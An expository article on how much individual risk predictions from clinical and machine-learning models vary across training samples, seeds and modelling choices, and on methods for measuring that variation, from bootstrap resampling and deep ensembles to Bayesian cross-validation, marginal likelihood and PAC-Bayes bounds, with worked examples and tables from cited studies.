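A medical model usually reports a probability, and small differences in it can change a treatment decision. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, used a simulation to measure how much this probability varies between models fitted to fresh training sets. Each set had 100 people, one useful predictor and ten irrelevant ones, and each model was a logistic regression with a lasso penalty. For a person with a true risk of about 50%, 1,000 models gave estimates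 from 14% to 85%. With 5,000 people per training set, the estimates for such a person stayed within roughly ten percentage points of the truth.

They also used records of 40,830 heart-attack patients to predict death within 30 days from seven characteristics. Refitting the model to resampled versions of the data changed a patient's estimated risk by only 0.27 percentage points on average. When they used a random subset of 300 patients instead, the estimate changed by 3 percentage points on average, and a patient whose original estimate was 50% could get a new estimate anywhere from 10% to 80%.

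The procedure mattered as well as the sample size. With 752 patients, a random forest with the software's default settings changed its estimates by 4.7 points on average. Limiting the depth of its trees to three reduced this to 1.9 points, the same as for the lasso.

In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) fitted logistic regressions and neural networks 100 times with new training sets and 100 times with new seeds on a fixed training set, to separate the effects of the data and the seed. On simulated data with 5,000 training cases, all the models had an average accuracy of 74.0% or 74.1%.

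For each patient, the study recorded the range containing the middle 95% of the estimated risks and the *flip rate*, the share of pairs of models that recommend different decisions. If 10 of 100 models recommend against treatment and the others recommend it, the flip rate is 18%. The neural networks were much less stable than logistic regression, and changing only the random seed could alter a patient's estimated risk about as much as using a completely new training set. This is close to the situation in which the grouped jackknife gives an estimate 4.6 times the true variance. In the simulated data, the instability was greatest for patients with intermediate risks.

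In *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026) asked whether a sample that meets the usual recommendations is large enough for stable individual predictions. According to *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, earlier recommendations aimed to estimate the overall risk precisely and limit overfitting. For a model of complications in pregnant women with pre-eclampsia, those criteria required at least 456 women. Riley and colleagues drew 1,000 training sets of this size from a large synthetic population and fitted several kinds of model to each.

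| Procedure | AUC | Average width of a woman's 95% range | Average distance from her true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ridge penalty | 0.74 | 22 points | 4.8 points |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.75 | 25 points | 5.1 points |
| Random forest, tree depth 3 | 0.72 | 21 points | 9.0 points |
| Random forest, tree depth 15 | 0.69 | 52 points | 11.2 points |
| Gradient boosting, tree depth 15 | 0.67 | 88 points | 22 points |

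Gradient boosting, which adds up many decision trees, could give the same woman almost any risk depending on the sample. The comparison favours logistic regression, because a logistic formula generated the true risks, and better settings would probably have helped the tree methods. Even so, the AUCs of the two random forests differ by only 0.03, while the ranges of predicted risk are more than twice as wide with the deeper trees, so the overall score can be a poor guide to how much one person's prediction depends on the sample.

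Stability does not guarantee accuracy either. The shallow forest made similar errors from one sample to the next, so it had the narrowest ranges in the table, but its estimates were nearly twice as far from the truth as those of ridge regression.

Some doctors already see a range for each patient's risk. CRASH, an online calculator for patients with brain injuries, gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval from 48% to 69%. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recommends that all clinical models provide such information, but leaves open whether a doctor should always share it with the patient. These intervals describe the uncertainty that comes from a limited sample, with the modelling choices held fixed.

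Other reasonable choices can change the estimate much more. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* compared cardiovascular risk models for English primary care that differed in how they handled missing data, regional variation and trends over time. It concluded that the choice of model could lead to the wrong statin recommendation for 3.8 million patients in England, mostly because the models treated the trend over time differently. The usual performance measures did not reveal the problem.

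In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of such choices and of sample size. They estimated the risk of malignancy for 100 real patients with an ovarian tumour. Combining 33 modelling approaches, six ways of defining or completing the data, and training data modelled on patients from three hospitals gave 594 scenarios. For each scenario they fitted models to 100 random samples, 59,400 models in all, and then repeated this with larger samples.

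| | 400 training cases | 10,000 training cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average 95% range for a patient, only the sample varies | 22 points | 4 points |
| Models that disagree with the majority decision, only the sample varies | 6% | 1% |
| Models that disagree with the majority decision, everything varies | 12% | 11% |

A larger sample almost eliminated the disagreement due to sampling, but hardly reduced the rest. With 10,000 training cases and all the choices included, the range for a patient still averaged 39 points, and for one patient it was 99. Yet the models' average AUC was between 0.92 and 0.93.

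The total depends on which choices the researchers included, and it weights every scenario equally. It also includes models based on data from hospitals in Rome and Malmö, although all 100 test patients came from Leuven. A doctor in Leuven would have good reason to prefer a model based on local patients, so not all of this disagreement is arbitrary. But every model used the same six predictors, and Barreñada and colleagues think they probably underestimated the full uncertainty.

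They argue that doctors can still justify using such a model if following its recommendations leads to better results for patients overall, even though another model with the same overall benefit might recommend surgery for different patients.

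## Methods that keep a distribution over models

To find out how much the prediction at an input $x$ could have differed, an analyst has to produce many models and keep them. The main methods vary the training data, vary the random seed, weight models by how well they explain the data, or collect every model that performs nearly as well as the best one. Each method gives a spread of predictions at every input, which a cross-validation estimate cannot do. But the spread leaves out any error that all the models share, so it can be narrow where the predictions are badly wrong.

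### Resampling the training data

The bootstrap uses the dataset as a stand-in for the population. The analyst draws hundreds of samples of size $n$ from the dataset with replacement and runs the learning procedure on each. The spread of the resulting predictions at $x$ estimates how much predictions would vary between fresh samples of size $n$ from the population.

For the line through the six points, a convenient version of the bootstrap keeps the inputs fixed. It draws six residuals with replacement, adds them to the fitted line to get new outcomes, and refits. The predictions at $x=10$ then have a standard deviation of 1.08, compared with 0.57 from the three fold lines after correction and 1.32 from the textbook formula. The bootstrap figure is too low because the line was fitted to the same six points, which makes the residuals smaller than the noise. This effect disappears in large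 samples.

The bootstrap also detects some of the instability that folds miss. With 60 ones among 100 coin flips, all ten fold models predicted 1, but about 3% of bootstrap models predict 0. About half of models trained on fresh samples of a fair coin would predict 0. The bootstrap share is much lower because the bootstrap resamples a dataset with 60% ones.

A random forest already consists of trees fitted to bootstrap samples. However, the spread of the trees shows how much a single tree varies, and the forest's average is usually steadier. Wager, Hastie and Efron (2013), in *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests*, estimate the variance of the average from the same trees, with a method called the *infinitesimal jackknife*. Let $N_i$ be the number of times that case $i$ appears in a tree's sample, and $t(x)$ the tree's prediction. The estimate is

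$$\hat V(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Cov}\big(N_i,\,t(x)\big)^2,$$

where the covariance is taken across trees. A large covariance means that the prediction at $x$ depends heavily on case $i$.

The formula is easy to check for a procedure that predicts the average outcome. The covariance for case $i$ is then $(y_i-\bar y)/n$, so with the six points the estimated variance of the prediction is 0.48, close to the usual estimate of 0.58. The point at $x=6$ contributes 41% of the 0.48.

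With too few trees, the covariances are mostly noise. According to Wager and colleagues, the direct version needs on the order of $n^{1.5}$ trees, and their corrected version only on the order of $n$. For a dataset of 10,000 cases, ignoring constant factors, that is a million trees for the direct version and 10,000 for the corrected one.

*Asymptotic Theory for Random Forests* (2014) proves that the method works in large samples for a broad class of forests and uses it to put 95% intervals around predicted house prices. These intervals describe the uncertainty of the forest's prediction. They don't give a range for an individual house's price, which would vary even if the average price were known exactly.

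### Networks trained from different seeds

A *deep ensemble* is a set of neural networks with the same design and training data but different starting weights and a different order of training cases. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) describes the usual practice for networks that replace engineering simulations, which is to use the average output as the prediction and the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty.

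For yes-or-no outcomes, analysts often split the uncertainty into two parts. Let $p_m$ be the probability of "yes" according to network $m$, $\bar p$ the average over $M$ networks, and $H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ the *entropy*, which is highest at 50%. Then

$$H(\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)}_{\text{average doubt}}+\underbrace{D}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

If every network gives a probability of 50%, all the uncertainty is doubt and $D$ is zero, whereas if half the networks give 0% and the other half 100%, all of it is disagreement. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which studies forecasts of El Niño, instead measures disagreement by the variance of the predicted probabilities.

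Because the networks share one dataset, their spread reflects only the seed variance. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, tested how much variance this leaves out on an artificial problem with one input. They trained 200 networks, ten on each of 20 fresh datasets, to measure the full variance of the predictions. An ordinary ensemble of ten networks underestimated it. Bootstrap ensembles, which also vary the data, still underestimated it in their experiments.

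### Posterior distributions

Bayesian methods start from a *prior*, a distribution over models chosen before seeing the data. They multiply each model's prior weight by the probability the model gives to the observed outcomes, then rescale the results to get the *posterior*.

Suppose the noise around the six points is Gaussian with a known variance of 0.68, and that all straight lines are equally plausible beforehand. The posterior for the height of the line at $x$ is then Gaussian. Its mean is the least-squares prediction, and its variance is

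$$0.68\left(\frac16+\frac{(x-3.5)^2}{17.5}\right).$$

If the assumptions hold, this also answers the doctor's question about error at a particular input. The expected squared error of the prediction is the posterior variance plus the noise variance, which gives 0.79 at $x=3.5$ and 2.43 at $x=10$.

A *Gaussian process* is a prior over curves instead of lines. The heights of the curve at any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, with a covariance $k(x,x')$ that usually falls with distance. Let $m$ be the prior mean, $K$ the matrix of covariances between the training inputs, $\mathbf k$ the vector of their covariances with $x$, and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. The posterior mean and variance at $x$ are

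$$m+\mathbf k^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}(\mathbf y-m),\qquad k(x,x)-\mathbf k^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\mathbf k.$$

For the six points, we can take a prior mean of 4, a prior standard deviation of 2, and a correlation of $e^{-d^2/8}$ between heights that are a distance $d$ apart. With the same noise variance as before, the two posteriors are:

| $x$ | Line: mean and standard deviation | Gaussian process: mean and standard deviation |
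|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4.33 ± 0.34 | 3.91 ± 0.53 |
| 6 | 6.62 ± 0.60 | 6.55 ± 0.66 |
| 10 | 10.28 ± 1.32 | 4.42 ± 1.98 |

The posteriors nearly agree at $x=6$, where there is a data point. At $x=10$ the linear model extends the trend, while the Gaussian process has almost returned to its prior, because the data are too far away to constrain the curve much. We can't tell from the six observations which is right. Each posterior measures the uncertainty within its own family of models, but not the chance that the other family is the better choice.

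### Sets of near-optimal models

A Rashomon set contains every model whose training loss is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest, so it doesn't require a prior. The lowest training loss of any line on the six points is 0.45. With a tolerance of 0.10, the set contains the lines with a training loss of at most 0.55, and their predictions range from 4.0 to 4.6 at $x=3.5$ and from 9.0 to 11.5 at $x=10$. For least squares, the width of this range is proportional to the posterior standard deviation at each $x$, and a tolerance of 0.113 would make the range extend exactly one posterior standard deviation on either side of the least-squares prediction. However, the analyst chooses the tolerance, so the range has no stated probability of containing the true line.

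In *Model Class Selection*, Cecil and Mentch (2025) apply the idea to whole classes of models, such as linear models, random forests and neural networks. They look for every class that contains at least one model with the lowest achievable risk. If a simple class is among them, an analyst may prefer it to a black box.

In the simplest version of the test, the analyst fits a model from each class to one part of the data and compares their losses on the rest, case by case. The test rejects a class if its model does worse than a competitor's by more than sampling noise would explain. Suppose a linear model has an average loss 0.05 higher than a forest's on 400 held-out cases, and the differences in loss have a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error is 0.04, so the gap is 1.25 standard errors, and a one-sided test at the 5% level does not reject the linear class.

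This does not show that the best linear model is as good as the best forest, because small samples leave many classes in the set. In large samples, a class that contains a best model stays in the set with the chosen probability if the fitting procedure finds a nearly optimal model in that class. The comparison uses average losses, so two classes in the set can still make very different predictions for the same patient.

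### Agreement without accuracy

All the models in a collection can make the same mistake. Suppose the average outcome is $x^2$, the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. An analyst fits straight lines to samples of 1,000 cases. At $x=0.5$, the lines' predictions average 0.333, with a standard deviation of 0.004. The true average there is 0.25, so the lines share an error about 20 times as large as their spread.

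Adding more models would not remove a bias they all share. If each model has a bias $b$ and independent random error with variance $v$, the average of $M$ models has a mean squared error of $b^2+v/M$, which never falls below $b^2$. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) found such a fixed bias in networks for particle physics and traced it to the limited range of functions the networks could represent.

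Cross-validation has an advantage here because it compares predictions with outcomes. In the example with $x^2$, its estimate would average 0.0156, of which 0.0056 comes from fitting a line to a curve. An analyst who knew the noise variance could see that the model was missing something, though the average alone would not show at which inputs.

Networks that also estimate the noise can mistake bias for noise. If the true noise variance at some input is 1 and the prediction is off by 2 from the true mean, the squared errors there average $1+2^2=5$. A network trained to match the size of its errors will estimate the noise variance at about 5. Jiménez and colleagues saw this in their artificial problem. Where the curve was hard to learn, the networks made similar wrong predictions and counted the error as noise, although there was almost no noise in that region.

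### Tests of spread against error

For data from the training distribution, the spread of the models' predictions is often a useful guide to their error. *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (2025) combined models of different designs that predict the forces on atoms. On test data, the rank correlation between the ensemble's uncertainty and its error was 0.87.

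The correlation between an ensemble's spread and its error depends on how the ensemble is built. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of building ensembles of 100 networks that predict energies and forces in carbon. The networks had similar errors on held-out configurations. The correlation was strongest for bootstrap ensembles, but their spread was often too small. It was generally weak for the other three methods, which used different random seeds, randomly switched off parts of a network, or saved one network at different stages of training.

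Kurniawan and colleagues then stretched and compressed the crystals by up to 10%, which took the networks beyond their training data. For graphene and graphite, the predictions worsened under large changes, and in many cases the spread of predictions grew too slowly to match the larger errors. For diamond, most of the correct energies lay outside the ensembles' one-standard-deviation bands, even though the training data included diamond at normal spacings.

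The spread of an ensemble's predictions does flag unfamiliar inputs in some problems. *Does System Size Matter in Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials?* (2026) trained an ensemble on ice with up to 288 atoms and tested it on systems of up to 1,728 atoms, including liquid water. In larger systems, the atom with the largest spread tended to be less like the training data and to have a larger prediction error. An ensemble doesn't compare new inputs with its training inputs, so the spread flags an unfamiliar input only if the members' predictions happen to differ there. An analyst has to check whether they do for each application.

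Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, describe a case in which disagreement between models moved in the wrong direction. They trained three networks to predict what happens when a simulated robot pushes a block, and measured the true error in the block's position. One step ahead, under familiar conditions, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.56, but it had fallen to 0.22 by 15 steps ahead.

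| Change during the run | Error compared with no change | Disagreement compared with no change |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 times | 0.77 times |
| Much higher friction | 1.45 times | 1.07 times |

Changing the lighting, which does not affect the block's motion, raised disagreement to 1.13 times its normal level. A threshold that gave false alarms in 5% of ordinary runs gave an alarm in only 2% of runs on the slippery floor.

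To find out why, Khan and Šiljak replaced the earlier video frames with copies of the current one, which removed all evidence of the block's motion. On the slippery floor, this changed the networks' errors by less than 3%. The networks had not learned to use the motion, so a change in it would not make their predictions disagree. The three networks had much less training than the published model they copied, which could affect how much they disagreed, but the published model did not use the motion either.

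Disagreement between models can also be a poor way to find errors under familiar conditions, because it leaves out the uncertainty in each model's own prediction. If five networks all give a probability of 50%, they agree perfectly, but their decision is no better than a coin flip. In simulations in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (Bernardino and Aparicio, 2026), a reviewer checked the 10% of decisions ranked most uncertain. Ranking by disagreement found 13 to 65 percentage points fewer of the errors than ranking by the entropy of the average prediction.

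Bernardino and Aparicio also prove, for a simple Gaussian model, that the extra information the members' scatter gives about errors shrinks at least as fast as $1/M$. A larger ensemble measures the scatter more precisely, but it also averages away more of the random error that the scatter describes, leaving the uncertainty common to all members.

Shared errors matter less when the analyst wants the difference between two predictions. If every model overstates support for a policy by ten points in each of two countries, the errors cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other. *Wrong Together* (2026) found this pattern in ensembles of models that simulate users' responses. Disagreement among the models identified invalid estimates of differences with an AUC of 0.87, which was 0.16 higher than for absolute levels.

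### Leave-one-out scores for a posterior

A Bayesian model predicts a whole distribution for each outcome. *Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation* therefore scores each case by the log of the density that the model, fitted without the case, gives to the actual outcome:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log g_i,\qquad g_i=\mathbb E_{-i}\big[p(y_i\mid\theta)\big].$$

Here $p(y_i\mid\theta)$ is the density that the model gives to the outcome when its parameters are $\theta$, and $\mathbb E_{-i}$ averages over the posterior fitted without case $i$. Higher scores are better. For the six points and the linear model with known noise, the scores are:

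| $x$ | Held-out error | Log density |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −1.10 |
| 2 | 1.47 | −2.03 |
| 3 | 1.07 | −1.52 |
| 4 | 0.97 | −1.39 |
| 5 | 0.42 | −0.99 |
| 6 | 0.80 | −1.32 |

The point at $x=1$ has the smallest error but not the best score. It lies at the edge of the data, so the model predicts it with a wide distribution, and a wide distribution gives a low density even to an outcome near its centre. A model therefore scores better if its distributions are narrow only where its predictions are accurate.

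The sum is −8.3, with a standard error of 0.9 by the usual formula. This sum again reduces performance to one number, even though the posterior describes uncertainty at every input. The individual scores measure local performance as noisily as ordinary held-out losses do.

Refitting a complicated posterior $n$ times can take too long. A common shortcut draws $S$ parameter values from the posterior for all the data. If $d_1,\dots,d_S$ are the densities that these values give to the outcome of case $i$, the estimate of $g_i$ is their harmonic mean:

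$$\frac{S}{1/d_1+\cdots+1/d_S}.$$

A single draw can dominate this formula. If four draws give densities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.001, the estimate is 0.004. *Pareto smoothing* reduces the influence of the largest terms and produces a diagnostic, $\hat k$, that measures how extreme they are. In *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, Vehtari and Bockting (2026) tested several methods on 37 combinations of models and data, with 100 runs each, and concluded that the smoothed estimate is trustworthy only if $\hat k$ is below 0.7 for every case. Refitting for every case can also give a wrong answer, for example when one is an extreme outlier, but their new check flags such failures.

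### When the standard error misleads

An accurately computed sum still varies from sample to sample. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues, 2020) shows that the sum's usual standard error is unreliable when the models make similar predictions, when the data contain outliers that the models do not fit, or when there are few cases.

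A simple example shows the trouble with similar models. One model predicts a constant, and the other adds an input that has no real effect. In large samples with known noise variance, the comparison depends on one standard Gaussian number $z$, which measures how strong the useless input looks by chance. The smaller model's true advantage in log score on $n$ new cases is $z^2/2$, because using a spurious effect makes predictions worse. Leave-one-out estimates the advantage as $1-z^2/2$, because the same spurious effect improves the fit to the existing data. The standard error of this estimate is approximately $|z|$.

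| $z$ | True advantage of the smaller model | Leave-one-out estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 |

The estimate moves in the opposite direction to the true value. It favours the larger model whenever $z^2$ exceeds 2, which happens in the 16% of samples where the larger model does the most harm. The errors have a true standard deviation of 1.41, so the reported standard error is too small in 84% of samples. None of these quantities depends on $n$, so more data does not help. Sivula and colleagues prove that the error distribution also stays strongly skewed, so a symmetric interval has the wrong shape. A bootstrap interval did no better in their experiments.

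The mistakes matter little in practice, because the two models predict nearly the same outcomes. Aki Vehtari, a co-author, suggested in a blog post about the paper that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error is likely to be reliable if the models fit the data reasonably well, there are more than about 100 cases, and the difference in total log score exceeds 4. If the difference is smaller, the standard error is a poor guide, but choosing the wrong model should make little difference to the predictions.

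### What the marginal likelihood adds

Bayesian model comparison traditionally uses the *marginal likelihood*, the probability that a model gave to all the data before seeing any of it. The online essay *Cross-Validation vs Bayesian Model Comparison* argues that the marginal likelihood includes evidence that cross-validation leaves out. For example, it compares a model that assumes a fair 100-sided die with one that learns the frequency of each face. When the simulated die was fair, the marginal likelihood increasingly favoured the fair model as the rolls accumulated, while the difference in cross-validation scores stayed nearly flat.

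Suppose half of 100 coin flips are heads. One model assumes a fair coin, and the other starts by treating every probability of heads as equally likely. The data are eight times as probable under the fair model as under the other. With 10,000 flips, also half heads, they are 80 times as probable. The fair model's total leave-one-out log score is 1.0 higher in both cases.

The flexible model eventually learns that the coin is fair, and from then on it predicts as well as the fair model. The marginal likelihood also counts its earlier, poorer predictions. Those matter to someone who wants to know whether the coin is symmetric, since a symmetric coin would make the fair model right from the start, but not to someone who only wants to predict the next flip.

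Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, show that the two approaches are closely related. Let $S(p)$ be the average log score per held-out case in leave-$p$-out cross-validation, over all possible held-out sets. They prove that

$$\log p(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\sum_{p=1}^{n}S(p).$$

This is because a joint probability is a product of predictions, each based on the outcomes before it, and the product is the same whatever order the outcomes are taken in. Averaging over all orders gives the sum.

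We can check this with the flexible coin model on two flips, one head and one tail. With no training data, the model gives each outcome a probability of 1/2, so $S(2)=\log(1/2)$. After one flip, it gives the opposite outcome a probability of 1/3, so $S(1)=\log(1/3)$. The sum is $\log(1/6)$, and 1/6 is the model's probability of a head followed by a tail.

The formula also shows why the marginal likelihood is sensitive to the prior. One term uses no training data at all, and a tenth of the terms use less than 5% of the data on average. Fong and Holmes illustrate this with 100 points scattered around a straight line. They compared a constant model with the line under different prior variances for the slope, and also computed a version of the sum that starts only after training on half the data:

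| Prior variance of the slope | Log marginal likelihood, constant | Log marginal likelihood, line | Score after training on half, constant | Score after training on half, line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −158.8 | −156.3 | −153.2 | −149.7 |
| 10,000 | −158.8 | −160.8 | −153.2 | −149.7 |

With the vague prior, the marginal likelihood is higher for the wrong model, because a prior that allows enormous slopes predicts the first few points very badly. After training on half the data, the prior hardly matters and the line scores better in both rows. The additional evidence in the marginal likelihood is therefore useful only if the prior reflects what the analyst actually expected. If the analyst chose it to be vague, the early terms mostly penalise that vagueness.

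### PAC-Bayes bounds and the word "pointwise"

*PAC-Bayes bounds* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") can guarantee that the risk of a distribution over models is low, without assuming that any of the models is true. Neither a leave-one-out score nor a marginal likelihood gives such a guarantee for a model.

The analyst chooses a prior $\pi$ over models before seeing the data, and may then choose any other distribution $Q$ after seeing it. For losses between 0 and 1, a standard version states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

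$$\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}[R(f)]\;\le\;\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}[\hat R(f)]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)+\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat R(f)$ is the training error of model $f$. The term $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)$ measures how far $Q$ has moved from the prior, so a distribution concentrated on models that the prior considered unlikely gets a weaker guarantee.

With 10,000 cases, an average training error of 5%, a KL term of 100 and $\delta=5\%$, the bound on the average risk is 12.4%. This risk is averaged over inputs as well as over the models in $Q$, so the bound would be the same if every model in $Q$ failed for the same 5% of patients.

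Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, use a related argument to obtain a separate bound for each trained network. The complexity of a network $f$ depends on how much prior probability lies on models that behave similarly to it. If $B(f,\varepsilon)$ is the set of models within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $f$, their basic bound has the form

$$R(f)-\hat R(f)\;\le\;C\left(\inf_{\varepsilon}\left\{\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(1/\pi(B(f,\varepsilon))\big)}{n}}\right\}+\text{small term}\right),$$

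with a constant $C$ that does not depend on the problem. If one millionth of the prior probability lies in the set and $n$ is 10,000, the square root is 0.037. Older bounds often use one complexity for a whole class of networks, which can be far too pessimistic for the network that training actually found.

The points in this "pointwise" theory are models. The quantity $R(f)$ is still the network's average loss over all inputs, whereas the pointwise risk $r(x)$ is the expected loss at a single input. Even a very tight bound of this kind for a medical network would not give its risk for a particular patient.
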